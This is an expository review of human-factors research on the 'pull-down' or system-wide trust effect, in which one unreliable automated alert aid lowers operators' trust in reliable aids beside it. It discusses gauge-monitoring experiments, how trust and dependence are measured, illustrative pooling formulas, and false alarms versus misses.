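# The pull-down effect: how one unreliable automated aid affects trust in the reliable aids beside it

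## How people monitor several automated aids and how their trust is measured

The pull-down effect occurs when an unreliable automated aid lowers people's trust in a reliable aid beside it, or makes them use the reliable aid less. An aid here is an automated device that monitors one part of a system and tells the operator whether something is wrong. Operators often have several at once. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, give the example of cars. An older car might have had only adaptive cruise control, while a current one probably combines it with collision warnings and lane-keeping assistance. Psychologists have studied whether a fault in one such device damages trust in the others since the early 1990s, and their results have been mixed.

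In much of this research, a participant steers a simulated aircraft on a screen, usually by keeping a cursor on a moving target, while also monitoring two gauges. When a gauge's reading leaves its safe range, a system has failed and the participant has to report it. Each gauge has its own aid, which displays either "failure" or "normal", and the participant can accept that diagnosis or read the gauge and decide alone. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) tested 36 people on this kind of task, with the tracking task representing the flight of an unmanned aircraft.

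An aid's reliability is the percentage of events on which it gives the correct answer. It can make two kinds of error. A false alarm reports a problem that does not exist, and a miss is silence or a "normal" reading when there is a problem. Two aids with the same reliability can differ in which errors they make. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had students track a target while monitoring a single gauge. One group had an aid that caught all 40 failures in 80 trials but raised 32 false alarms. Another group had an aid that raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both aids were right on 48 of the 80 trials, a reliability of 60%.

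Trust is the operator's attitude that an aid will help achieve a goal under uncertainty, and researchers usually measure it by asking for a rating. Dependence is a matter of behaviour: it covers anything an operator does that follows the aid. The commonest measure of it is the agreement rate, the share of an aid's recommendations that the operator accepts. Two narrower words separate the aid's two outputs. Compliance means acting when the aid raises an alarm. Reliance means refraining from action, or from checking, when the aid signals that all is well. (Some authors use "reliance" for any use of automation at all, which blurs the distinction.)

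Suppose the aid on the left-hand gauge is wrong 30% of the time and the aid on the right-hand gauge is never wrong. Does the operator also come to doubt the right-hand aid? *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used these reliability levels, 70% and 100%, in a version with four gauges.

Operators with component-specific trust base their trust in each aid on that aid's own record, while those with system-wide trust base it partly or wholly on the record of the whole set. In Keller and Rice's strong version of system-wide trust, the operator merges experience with all the aids into one perceived reliability for the entire system. Lopez and colleagues count any spill-over from one aid to another as system-wide trust, even if the operator can tell the aids apart perfectly well. The pull-down is the loss of trust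 in a reliable aid caused by an unreliable aid beside it. Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, call this the "contagion effect".

### What one imperfect aid does to its user

When people work with a single aid, they depend on it less as its reliability falls. In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled earlier experiments and found that people with an aid do worse than people without one when its reliability is below roughly 70 to 75%. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) puts the threshold at about 75% and adds that people may keep depending on an aid below that level even when they would do better to ignore it.

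This threshold is a rough estimate. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, described the 2007 analysis as informal and carried out a more rigorous one on 12 studies. They estimated the crossover point at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%, which includes 70% but not 75%. The lower end would imply that an aid that is usually wrong is still worth having, a result that reflects noise in the data more than the value of such aids.

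The task also matters. Xu, Ma and colleagues, in *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks*, found that automation that was around 55% reliable made no difference to people recognising types of vehicle. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids that were 85% and 96% reliable improved performance in a signal-detection task, unlike an aid that was 60% reliable.

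An aid that is 70% reliable, which experimenters often pair with a perfect one, is near the point where an aid stops being worth relying on. An operator who mostly ignores it may be behaving sensibly. But operators who rely less on the perfect aid because of the other aid's errors lose good advice, at least in hindsight, since the perfect aid was always right.

### The comparison that a test needs

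Comparing how operators treat the two aids can't show whether a pull-down has occurred. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that they rate the faulty aid at 50 on a 100-point scale and the perfect aid at 80. The gap shows that they can tell the aids apart. But 80 may be what these operators would give a perfect aid regardless of the aid beside it, in which case their trust is component-specific. Or they might have given it 95 if the other aid had been reliable, in which case it has lost 15 points.

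Measuring the pull-down effect requires a control condition. The experimenter tests the same reliable aid, on the same gauge and with the same events, once beside other reliable aids and once beside an unreliable one. Since only the neighboring aids change, a difference in how operators treat the reliable aid is evidence of the effect. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, followed this logic in a survey. One group imagined a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and another imagined the flight without the fault. Both groups then rated their trust in other equipment, such as the autopilot and the landing gear. The test for the pull-down effect compares the two groups' ratings of that other equipment, rather than ratings of the masks and the autopilot.

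Agreement rates can exaggerate how much less people depend on an unreliable aid, because the operator can usually see the gauge and reject bad advice. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students with the false-alarm-prone aid accepted 93% of the true alarms and only 35% of the false ones. Over all 80 trials, they agreed with the aid about 70% of the time, compared with about 94.5% for a group with a perfect aid. Nearly all of this difference came from bad advice that the students were right to reject. When the false-alarm-prone aid was right, they still agreed with it about 93% of the time. Even someone who trusted neither aid and read both gauges with equal care would agree less often with the unreliable one. The control condition removes this problem because the reliable aid gives the same correct advice in both versions of the experiment.

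Some researchers use people as their own controls instead. Lopez and colleagues asked 82 students to set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, by hand or with an aid for each room. All four aids were 100% reliable in the first block of trials, and one fell to 60% in the second. This design shows how each person's trust changed, and it needs fewer participants. But everyone met the faulty aid in the later block, so boredom or practice could also have changed the scores. Adding a group with four perfect aids in both blocks would measure those effects.

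### Why ratings and behaviour can disagree

Even with a good control condition, the researcher has to decide what to compare, and the decision can change the answer.

The smart-home experiment is a clear case. Its participants marked their trust in each room's aid on a scale from 0 to 100, and the question explained trust as belief in the aid's accuracy. In one group, a single simulated voice assistant controlled all four rooms. When one room's aid became unreliable, these participants changed their ratings of every aid, but they cut back their use of only the unreliable one. Their ratings point to system-wide trust and their behaviour to component-specific trust. (In a second group, where each room had its own voice, ratings fell for the faulty aid alone, which makes it less likely that the passage of time explains the first result.)

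People who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the literature and found that the correlation between the two was, on average, quite low. Automation use also depends on the aid's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and the operator's prior experience, according to Patton (2023) in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. A pilot who doubts an aid may still follow it because there is no time to check it while flying. Another may trust the aid but still glance at the gauge because doing so takes little effort. Trust ratings alone therefore cannot establish that a pull-down effect would change operators' behavior, a limitation that Rice and colleagues acknowledge in their own survey.

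Behavioural measures can also miss a loss of trust. If an operator begins to doubt the perfect aid and reads its gauge every time, each reading will confirm that the aid is right, so the operator will keep agreeing with it. The agreement rate will stay close to 100% even though the operator no longer depends on the aid. A pull-down will lower agreement mainly where the gauge is hard to read or there is too little time to read it properly. Dixon and colleagues deliberately made their gauge hard to read. Students had to combine a bar with a needle and compare the result with a target range that changed every 30 seconds. Even students with the perfect aid wrongly rejected 4% of its alarms and 7% of its silences.

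Response times can reveal hesitation that agreement rates miss, because an operator who checks the gauge before acting on an alarm responds more slowly, even if the response is the same. But an unreliable aid also gives the operator more to do. When the reliable aid raises its alarm, the operator may be busy with the unreliable aid's gauge and respond late without trusting the reliable aid any less. Comparing response times with the control condition can show that the unreliable aid slowed the operator, but not whether it did so through doubt or added workload.

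Different behavioural measures can also lead to opposite conclusions about whether an alert has become more or less useful. Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots an alert for conflicts with other aircraft that was right about 75% of the time. In one experiment, its errors were half misses and half false alarms; in the other, false alarms outnumbered misses by four to one. With more false alarms, the pilots complied less with the alert but did better at the tracking task that represented flying.

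Checking an aid's work is the behavior closest to what the pull-down is supposed to change, but it is hard to observe. Lopez and colleagues counted manual overrides, the trials on which a participant gave a task to an aid and then also did it by hand. Overrides were so rare that the measure had almost no room to fall, so it provided little information about any of the aids. Researchers can also track eye movements, though *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* describes the evidence on how trust relates to where people look as scarce.

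Dixon and colleagues measured checking indirectly, by how much it worsened tracking. They counted tracking error only in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. Students had no prompt to look at the gauge in that period, so poor tracking suggested that they were looking at it anyway. Mean error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone one. The report lists means of 131 with a perfect aid and 98 with no aid, but according to its text, students tracked better with the perfect aid than with none, so the two figures are probably swapped. Either way, students with an imperfect aid tracked worse than both of these groups. Each group had only about eight students, so the sizes of these differences are approximate.

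Those students had good reason to check, since their aids were wrong on 40% of trials. An operator who checks an accurate aid takes the same attention away from flying only to confirm what the aid has already signalled. If the gauge is hard to read, the operator may also misread it and overrule the aid when it is right. Lopez and colleagues list slower responses, worse task performance and more verification among the drawbacks that earlier experimenters found with reliable aids. They also describe a processing plant that is safe only while every subsystem works. General distrust would be the right policy there, and an operator should perhaps stop using all the subsystems as soon as one becomes unreliable.

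## What separate, pooled and contrasting judgments of aids predict

An operator who works with a faulty aid and a perfect one might judge each by its own record, judge both by their combined record, or rate the perfect one more highly because the other is so poor. The simple formulas below illustrate how trust would differ between these cases; they were written for this report and do not come from the experiments. They assume that the operator knows how often each aid has been right, and that trust follows the operator's estimate of an aid's reliability.

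### Estimates for two aids

Let r_i be the true reliability of aid i, and m the mean reliability of all the aids. Under separate judgment, the operator's estimate for each aid is r_i. Under full pooling the estimate for every aid is m, which matches Keller and Rice's claim that operators form one overall reliability value. Partial pooling mixes the two:

estimate for aid i = (1 − w) × r_i + w × m

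The weight w runs from 0, where the operator judges the aids separately, to 1, where the pooling is complete.

Suppose one aid is 70% reliable and the other 100%, for a mean of 85%. In the control condition, both aids are perfect and the operator estimates both at 100%. If the operator judges the aids separately, the estimate for the reliable aid stays at 100% and the estimate for the faulty one falls 30 points to 70%. With full pooling, both estimates fall 15 points to 85%. If w is 0.5, each estimate lands halfway between its separate and pooled values, so the reliable aid's falls 7.5 points to 92.5% and the faulty aid's falls 22.5 points to 77.5%.

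Pooling therefore leads people to rate the faulty aid at 77.5%, although its record is 70%. Experimenters could test for this with a second control group that uses two 70% aids. Pooling predicts that people will trust a 70% aid less in this group than when it is paired with a perfect aid, while separate judgment predicts no difference.

A contrast effect is a rise in the operator's estimate for the reliable aid, as happened in one group of the smart-home experiment by Lopez and colleagues. An estimate that is already 100% cannot rise, so the effect can appear only where people would otherwise underrate the reliable aid.

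### What happens as reliable aids are added

If one of n aids is 70% reliable and the rest are 100% reliable, their mean reliability is (100 − 30/n)%, so each added reliable aid reduces the faulty one's effect on the mean. The table shows how many percentage points the estimate for each reliable aid drops.

| Judgment | Two aids | Four aids | Eight aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
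| Full pooling | 15 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| Partial pooling, w = 0.5 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 1.875 |
| General dislike, 15 points | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The last row gives a different kind of explanation, that errors might make the operator dislike the whole system. Every aid would then lose the same amount of trust, in addition to any loss its own record warrants. This extra loss could depend on how annoying the errors are, and it need not shrink when six reliable aids are added. An effect as strong with eight aids as with two would therefore count against averaging. A weaker effect with eight aids would not rule out dislike, since the operator may also be less annoyed when seven of the eight work well.

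People may give errors more weight than correct answers, in which case averaging predicts that the effect shrinks by less than half each time the number of aids doubles. If an operator counts the faulty aid three times in a full average, for example, trust in the reliable aids falls by 22.5 points with two aids, 15 with four and 9 with eight.

Comparing the published gauge experiments is a poor test of this prediction. Rice and colleagues recount that the faulty aid made up half of the system in the original two-gauge experiment, and that later experiments reduced its share to a quarter and then an eighth. But the first four-gauge experiment also dropped the second task and replaced false alarms with misses, so a difference in the size of the effect could come from any of these changes.

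The predictions also depend on which aids the operator averages together. Lopez and colleagues point out that people work out from the interface how a system divides into parts, and that these divisions need not match the underlying software. Someone who sees four gauges as two pairs might average within each pair. Under full pooling, the perfect aid paired with the faulty one would then lose 15 points, and the other two would lose nothing. An experimenter who averaged the three reliable aids together would record a loss of 5 points and miss that it all came from one aid.

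The survey by Rice and colleagues provides some evidence for general dislike. Its participants had no record for the devices that had not failed, so they could not average records as the formula describes. People who said they felt more negative when automated devices fail lost more trust in those other devices. These feelings accounted for 21% of the variation in the loss when participants imagined a flight, and 18% when they imagined a drive in a rental car. But they also accounted for 16% of the variation in lost trust in the failed device for the flight, and 15% for the drive. Partial pooling could produce the same correlation. If the other devices lose a fixed share of the trust lost in the failed one, people who react more strongly to the failure will lose more trust in all the devices.

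### The spread ratio

A 15-point fall in estimated reliability need not lower a trust rating by 15 points, because one participant may use the whole rating scale and another only the middle. The spread ratio partly corrects for this by dividing the fall in trust in the reliable aid by the fall in trust in the unreliable one. In the example with two aids and w at 0.5, the ratio is 7.5 divided by 22.5, or one third. If ratings moved only half as far as estimates, the falls would be 3.75 and 11.25, and the ratio would still be one third.

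The ratio is 0 under separate judgment and 1 under full pooling. A contrast effect makes it negative. Under partial pooling with one faulty aid among n, it is

w / (n(1 − w) + w)

For a given w, the ratio depends on the number of aids but not on the reliability of the faulty one. With w at 0.5, the ratio falls from one third with two aids to one fifth with four and one ninth with eight. The same ratio therefore implies more pooling in an experiment with more aids. A ratio of one third requires a w of 0.5 with two aids and 0.8 with eight.

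General dislike can also give a ratio of one third. If every aid loses 15 points through dislike and the faulty aid loses another 30 for its errors, the reliable aid falls by 15 points and the faulty one by 45. An experimenter who finds this ratio with two aids can't tell whether dislike or partial pooling produced it, because the size of the falls depends on how participants use the scale. Adding perfect aids could separate the explanations, since the ratio would drop under partial pooling but stay the same under general dislike, provided the amount of dislike didn't change.

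The ratio works best for trust ratings. Agreement rates overstate how far trust in the faulty aid falls, which makes the denominator too large and the pull-down look too small. The ratio is also unstable when trust in the faulty aid barely falls, because a small measurement error can then change it greatly.

### When it makes sense to generalise

A pull-down can be justified when two aids read the same sensor, run the same software or come from the same maker, because an error by one is then evidence about the other. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on trust between people and in machines, distinguish three kinds of information on which people base their trust: what the automation does, how it works, and why its designers built it. They say people use one kind to infer another. An operator who sees an aid make errors may conclude that its algorithm is unsuitable,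 and that conclusion would apply to any other aid with the same algorithm.

How far an operator should generalise from one aid's failure depends on what else the operator knows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one aid has failed and the operator thinks there is an even chance that a second aid shares the fault. The second aid is 70% reliable if it has the fault and perfect otherwise. The operator should then estimate its reliability at 85%, the same as under full pooling. If the second aid goes on to give ten correct answers in a row, which a 70% reliable aid would do only about once in 35 attempts, the chance of a shared fault falls below 3%. The estimate should then rise to just over 99%, and an operator who keeps it at 85% is making an error.

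This assumes that the operator finds out whether each answer was right. Without that feedback, suspicion of the second aid could reasonably last much longer. Participants in an experiment may also be unable to tell that the experimenter programmed each aid separately, so generalising at the start is not obviously irrational. A pull-down that persists after the reliable aid has built up a track record is stronger evidence of a bias.

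In *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, a presentation on drones and fighter pilots, Mator and Piper call component-specific trust ideal because the performance of unrelated systems would not bias the operator. This is right for unrelated aids, but if two aids share a sensor, an operator who ignored one aid's errors would lose information about the other.

If people generalise because they suspect a common cause, the pull-down should be weaker between aids that do obviously different jobs. In a master's thesis, *The effectiveness of system-wide trust repair strategies*, Atchley (2023) tested this with three automated tasks that differed in appearance and function. When the automation for one task, which involved animals, became less reliable, trust fell for that task alone. The common-cause explanation predicts this result, but the support is weak because, as Atchley warned,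 coding problems in another task compromised the findings.

Operators can also trust each aid separately but still treat them all the same way. In the processing plant that Lopez and colleagues describe, an operator could accurately estimate each subsystem's reliability and still shut down every subsystem after a single fault.

Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for how finely trust distinguishes the parts of a system. When specificity is high, a person's trust reflects the capabilities of particular functions and modes, and when it is low, trust reflects the capabilities of the system as a whole. In the formula for partial pooling, a larger w means lower functional specificity. Lee and See expect high specificity to make trust more likely to match what a given part can do, but they note that people may need specific information about each part to develop such specific trust.

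They distinguish specificity from two other properties of trust. Calibration is the match between trust and what the automation can do. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review, applies all three ideas to programming tools. Poor resolution is easy to mistake for pooling. For example, an operator might judge each aid strictly by its own record but rate an aid that is 70% reliable at 80 out of 100 and a perfect aid at 85. The small gap may look like pooling, but there is no pull-down, because the operator would also rate the perfect aid at 85 beside another perfect aid.

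### What "system-wide trust" means

Researchers have used the term "system-wide trust" for several of these patterns. Rice and colleagues first describe an operator who ignores each aid's own reliability and goes by the system as a whole, which is full pooling. They then restate this as one unreliable aid lowering trust in the others, a description that partial pooling or general dislike would fit equally well. Elsewhere they write that operators who find one aid unreliable treat all the others as unreliable. Taken literally, this is a third claim, that operators trust every aid only as much as the worst one. Trust in perfect aids beside a 70% reliable aid would then fall by 30 points, whether there were two aids or eight.

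How researchers should read an experiment depends on what they mean by system-wide trust. *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) starts from earlier findings that people apply trust broadly instead of fitting it to each component. According to Lopez and colleagues, participants in the study received feedback on how every component was performing. They no longer trusted all the components equally, but the unreliable one still lowered their trust in the reliable ones. This result contradicts full pooling, because people with only one estimate for the whole system could not have trusted its components differently. Lopez and colleagues still count it as system-wide trust because they use the term for any spill-over.

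They apply the same rule to contrast effects, so they count a rise in trust in a reliable aid as support for system-wide trust, just as they count a fall. Defined this broadly, the theory is very hard to refute, because its rival, component-specific trust, is true only if the influence between aids is exactly zero, and no experiment can establish that. A small study that finds no significant change might easily have missed the fall of less than two points that partial pooling predicts for eight aids.

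The broad theory also doesn't specify how large the influence will be or when it will occur. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that no theory seems to explain when people adopt one strategy or the other. They suggest that it might depend on conditions such as how different the aids seem, how long people have used them, and how free people are to choose whether to use them. An operator who is under time pressure or has a second task may feel unable to manage without the automation, and they suspect that this leaves little scope for judging each aid separately. These are guesses about what determines w in the formula.

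In *Trust in systems*, Atchley, Barr and colleagues (2024) argue that findings on trust in systems contain many unresolved inconsistencies, and that current research risks being wasted effort unless the field resolves them first. They list 17 questions that researchers need to answer before they can understand how users form trust, and propose three more to ask in every study. Their critique covers several topics, including contagion, individual differences and the effects of the environment, so it is not specifically about system-wide trust.

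A 2015 model by Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir divides trust into dispositional, situational and learned trust. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, situational trust varies with the circumstances, and learned trust comes from experience with the system. The competing explanations of the pull-down effect fall in different parts of this model. Pooling concerns learned trust, because the operator combines the records of several aids. A general dislike of devices that fail may be closer to a disposition, in which case the same people should show the pull-down effect with gauges, cars and aircraft.

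## Gauge-monitoring experiments with two and four aids

Before 2009, researchers studying imperfect automation had mostly given each operator a single aid. Keller and Rice gave each participant two, one for each gauge they watched while steering a simulated drone, and varied how reliable the aids were.

They concluded that people applied one overall impression of reliability to both aids. The abstract of their conference paper includes this conclusion but not the means, standard deviations or tests behind it, so a spread ratio can't be calculated from the abstract.

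### The reliability levels in the two-gauge experiment

In 2016, Rice and colleagues wrote that the reliability levels had been 100%, 85% and 75%. Keller and Rice don't give the levels in their abstract, but the figures are probably right because Stephen Rice worked on both papers. Rice and colleagues also wrote that the next experiment used misses instead of false alarms, which implies that the imperfect aids in this one gave false alarms.

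With those three levels, an experimenter can check whether the pull-down grows as the companion aid becomes less reliable. The table uses the earlier pooling formula to show the reliability, in per cent, that an operator would attribute to a perfect aid.

| Reliability of the other aid | Separate judgment | Partial pooling, w = 0.5 | Full pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 85% | 100 | 96.25 | 92.5 |
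| 75% | 100 | 93.75 | 87.5 |

If trust in the perfect aid fell steadily down the rows, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If it fell by the same amount beside either imperfect aid, people would seem to be reacting to whether the other aid made errors, not to how many it made. The 85% aid is the more interesting of the two because it is accurate enough to help its user by every published estimate of the threshold. A pull-down beside it would mean that adding a useful aid had made people use a perfect one less.

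### One judgment for both aids, or two that influence each other?

To support Keller and Rice's conclusion, an experimenter has to show that people treat the two aids alike, not just that one aid affects trust in the other. A small experiment can easily miss a difference in how people treat them.

Thirty-six people is a small sample for this purpose. An experiment comparing two groups of 18 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is nearly a full standard deviation, which is large for a psychology experiment. If everyone uses both aids, the experimenter can compare each person's results with the two aids, and could detect an average difference about half as large as the standard deviation of those individual differences. Statistically significant effects in small samples also tend to be overestimates.

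Lopez and colleagues describe the gauge experiments in milder terms. They say participants did not completely tell the aids apart and lost trust in the reliable aids too, but less than in the unreliable one. That would put the spread ratio between 0 and 1, while a single estimate for the whole system would make it exactly 1.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to if the lesser amount comes from agreement rates, which exaggerate the loss of trust in a faulty aid. This is plausible, since Rice and colleagues note that the original findings came from behaviour, not ratings. It would be fairer to compare agreement rates only for correct advice, because an operator reading the gauge would then have no good reason to disagree with either aid.

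Keller and Rice also published a journal article, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). It appeared in December 2009 in a volume of the *Journal of General Psychology* dated 2010, and later authors cite it under both years. It runs to 15 pages, compared with six for the conference paper. Both publications concern two aids and a simulated flight, and they may well report on the same 36 people. Unless the samples prove to be different, the two should count as one experiment in any tally of the evidence.

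### Four gauges and one task

Keller and Rice's experiment left open how widely the result would apply. Rice and colleagues note that the sample was small and came from one university, and that the unreliable aid made up half of the system because there were only two gauges. In *Using system-wide trust theory to make predictions about dependence*, Rice and Geels (2010) changed the task in several ways at once. The table lists each change with the doubt it addresses.

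| Two gauges | Four gauges | Doubt about the first result |
|---|---|---|
| One perfect aid for each faulty one | Three perfect aids for each faulty one | People may generalise only when half the system is faulty |
| Tracking and monitoring together | Monitoring alone | People may be too busy to judge each aid |
| False alarms | Misses | The effect may depend on needless alarms |
| No reported variation in what people were told | Varied information and feedback | People may not know which aid is at fault |

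Rice and Geels found that people's dependence on the aids was still system-wide under almost all of these conditions. The effect can therefore occur without false alarms or a second task, and when three of the four aids are perfect.

The experiment is less informative about the size of the effect. Rice and Geels call the pattern pervasive in their abstract, but that word describes how many conditions showed the effect, not how strong it was. A pervasive but weaker effect would fit the prediction that pooling does less damage with four aids than with two.

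Removing the tracking task did not necessarily make the work easy, because participants had twice as many gauges to watch and twice as many records to keep in mind. If people pool their impressions because remembering four separate records is hard, a single task with four gauges could produce as much pooling as two tasks with two gauges. To test the workload explanation properly, an experimenter would keep the number of gauges fixed and add or remove the tracking task.

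Switching to misses changed which of an aid's signals people had reason to doubt. When an aid makes only misses, its "failure" reports are always right and its "normal" readings are sometimes wrong. A participant who generalised sensibly from this aid to the other three would keep acting on their alarms but would look at their gauges more often when they signalled that all was well. In the terms used earlier, reliance would fall and compliance would not. An overall agreement rate mixes the two. If a participant accepted 98% of the perfect aids' "failure" reports and 88% of their "normal" readings, and the two were equally common, the overall rate would be 93%. Someone who accepted 93% of each would have the same rate, but would have lost faith in the aids more generally. (Tunstall and colleagues took up this difference with eight gauges.)

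### A second report on four gauges

The following year, Geels and colleagues presented a conference paper describing an experiment that closely resembles this one. Participants again monitored four gauges and received varying information and feedback. Performance again improved, but agreement rates still followed a largely system-wide pattern. The paper also gives the aids' reliability levels, which were 70% and 100%.

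It is unclear whether Geels and colleagues reported a new experiment or the same one as Rice and Geels. Both teams said they wanted to extend the two-gauge study to more aids. In their 2016 review of experiments with multiple aids, Rice and colleagues described only one with four gauges, along with one with two and one with eight. That is weak evidence of a shared data set, since they also left out a 2011 experiment on visual grouping. But the overlap is large enough that the two papers should not count as independent confirmations of each other.

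Going by its title, the 2011 paper applies the reliance-compliance model, which separates responses to alarms from responses to silence, but in the abstract Geels and colleagues report only agreement rates. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) used almost the same title, *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, for an experiment with eight gauges in which they compared false alarms with misses. Anyone who cites the 2011 paper for that comparison has probably mixed up the two.

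An aid that is 70% reliable overall can still be poor at detecting failures. Suppose that a gauge fails on half of the trials, as in the single-gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues. If the aid's only errors are misses, it would fail to report 60% of the failures. Most of its correct responses would come on trials when nothing was wrong, and an aid that never gave an alert would also be correct on those trials. If the four-gauge experiments used aids like this, they tested whether a very poor failure detector reduces trust in three perfect ones. They would tell us less about the effect of an aid that errs only occasionally.

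### Did information and feedback weaken the effect?

If people generalise because they don't know which aids to trust, telling them should help. In experiments of this kind, "information" usually means a description of the aids' reliability before the task, and "feedback" means telling participants afterwards whether a diagnosis was correct. Neither Rice and Geels nor Geels and colleagues define the terms in their abstracts. Both would help participants learn that three of the aids were perfect, and would give them much less reason to suspect a fault that all four aids share.

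Overall performance improved in both reports, but this could happen without any change in how people treat the perfect aids. In an invented example, four gauges have 100 events each, and one gauge's aid gives wrong advice on 30 of them. Participants accept 90% of good advice from every aid, and they catch 10 of the 30 errors. They answer correctly on 270 of the 300 events with perfect aids and on 73 of the 100 with the faulty one, for a total of 343 out of 400. After feedback, they watch the faulty aid more closely and catch 20 of its errors. Their score rises to 353, or from about 86% to 88%, although they still reject 10% of the perfect aids' advice.

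Feedback could raise agreement with the perfect aids just as much when no aid is faulty. That would benefit anyone who works with the system, but it would not remedy the pull-down. To test whether feedback reduces the pull-down, an experimenter would need four groups: people with a faulty aid and people with only perfect aids, each with and without feedback. The experimenter could then check whether the faulty aid lowers agreement with the perfect ones by less when people receive feedback.

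Information and feedback may have reduced the effect somewhat, judging by the wording of both abstracts. Rice and Geels found the system-wide pattern under "almost all" of the manipulations, so it was presumably weaker or absent in at least one condition. Geels and colleagues call the strategy "largely" system-wide. Neither phrase identifies the exception or shows how much participants still judged each aid separately. It is reasonable to conclude that information and feedback did not reliably remove the effect, but not that they had no influence on it. Walliser and colleagues later found a similar result when they gave feedback to people supervising drones.

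Whether pull-down despite feedback points to a bias depends on when in the session it occurred. Suppose agreement with the perfect aids is 20 points lower for the first 20 trials and then recovers completely for the remaining 60. The average drop over the session is 5 points, the same as if agreement had been 5 points lower throughout. People in the first case were cautious for a while and then learned, as they should have, while people in the second never learned. The abstracts of the two- and four-gauge papers don't include trial numbers, session lengths or results by block, so the reported patterns fit either case.

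### Visual grouping and the cost to performance

People see items as belonging together when they are close to each other, look alike or sit inside the same border. Gestalt psychologists described these principles in the early twentieth century. The layout of a display might therefore determine which aids an operator groups together. Bean, Rice and Keller (2011) applied this idea to the pull-down effect in a five-page human factors conference paper, *The effect of Gestalt psychology on the system-wide trust strategy in automation*.

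If operators average their trust within visual groups, as in the earlier example of two pairs of gauges, a designer could limit the pull-down simply by moving gauges apart or drawing a line between them. If layout makes no difference, the operator's idea of "the system" must come from something else, such as all the aids doing the same job. Grouping could also make aids seem more alike within a group and more different between groups, in which case operators would trust a perfect aid less if it were in the faulty aid's group and correspondingly more if it were outside it.

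Lopez and colleagues summarise the experiment without mentioning the grouping. They describe a flight simulation in which subsystems varied in reliability, and report that adopting system-wide trust worsened people's performance with every subsystem, reliable or not. They don't say how much performance worsened, or whether it was measured by accuracy or speed.

A participant who always follows a perfect aid gets every answer right, so wrong answers on its gauge come from overruling the aid or not responding. Lower accuracy there would show that doubt, or at least divided attention, had harmed performance, whereas slower responses could come from added workload alone.

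Whether system-wide trust caused the loss in performance is a separate question. A faulty aid can lower trust and also worsen performance by taking up attention, without the lower trust contributing to the poorer performance. Showing that the people who pooled most also performed worst would help, though people who find the task hard might do both. A manipulation that reduced pooling without making the gauges easier to read would be a better test. Visual grouping could work if the new layout did not change how far the eye had to travel.

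### Who took part, and how alike the aids were

The participants in the two-gauge experiment all came from one university and were presumably students. They were not trained operators of the systems they monitored, and knew only what the experimenter told them and what they saw on the screen. A pilot, by contrast, may know which warnings share a sensor or a power supply, so it is hard to guess whether professionals would show a smaller pull-down than students or just a more selective one.

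The similarity of the aids probably encouraged people to generalise from one to the others. Each aid diagnosed failures on a gauge, and a participant could reasonably have taken them for four copies of one product. Most cockpits and cars contain devices that do different things, so an experiment with near-identical aids may exaggerate how far distrust would spread among them. It is a better model of a control room with a row of similar alarms.

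Later gauge experiments extended the two-gauge task rather than repeating it exactly. Rice was an author of all of them, including the one with eight gauges. The series shows that one research group could obtain the effect with different numbers of gauges and different kinds of error, but any quirk in how the group built its gauges or scored agreement could have carried over from one experiment to the next.

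## False alarms and misses in the eight-aid experiments

The two- and four-gauge experiments differed in too many ways to show whether false alarms or misses reduce dependence on the perfect aids more. Two papers from 2013 describe a direct comparison, with eight gauges and one faulty aid whose errors were either all false alarms or all misses. A theory about single aids motivated the comparison. It predicts that the two kinds of error affect people's behaviour differently.

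### Meyer's compliance-reliance model

Joachim Meyer set out this theory in 2001 and 2004. He treated acting on an alarm (compliance) and trusting a silence (reliance) as separate behaviours, each with its own cause. False alarms reduce compliance, so the operator takes longer to act on an alarm or ignores it. Misses reduce reliance, so the operator checks the gauge more often while the aid is silent and has less attention for other tasks.

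Dixon and colleagues read Meyer as implying, though not quite stating, that false alarms affect only compliance and misses affect only reliance. In their own experiment, only 56% of the false-alarm-prone aid's alarms were true, but it was always right when it stayed silent. The miss-prone aid's alarms were always true, but it missed a failure in 44% of its silences. A well-informed operator would therefore sensibly check only the first aid's alarms and the second aid's silences.

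With several aids, people might also generalise from one aid's alarms to the other aids' alarms, and separately from its silences to their silences. False alarms by one aid would then reduce compliance with the others more than misses would, while misses would reduce reliance on them more. But if both types of error lower a single, general trust in the aids, the type that lowers it more should cause the larger drop in both compliance and reliance.

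### Tests with a single aid

In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, 32 students each completed 20 practice trials and then 80 experimental trials. Every trial lasted 30 seconds, and afterward the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student had responded correctly. Students with an imperfect aid knew in advance which error to expect.

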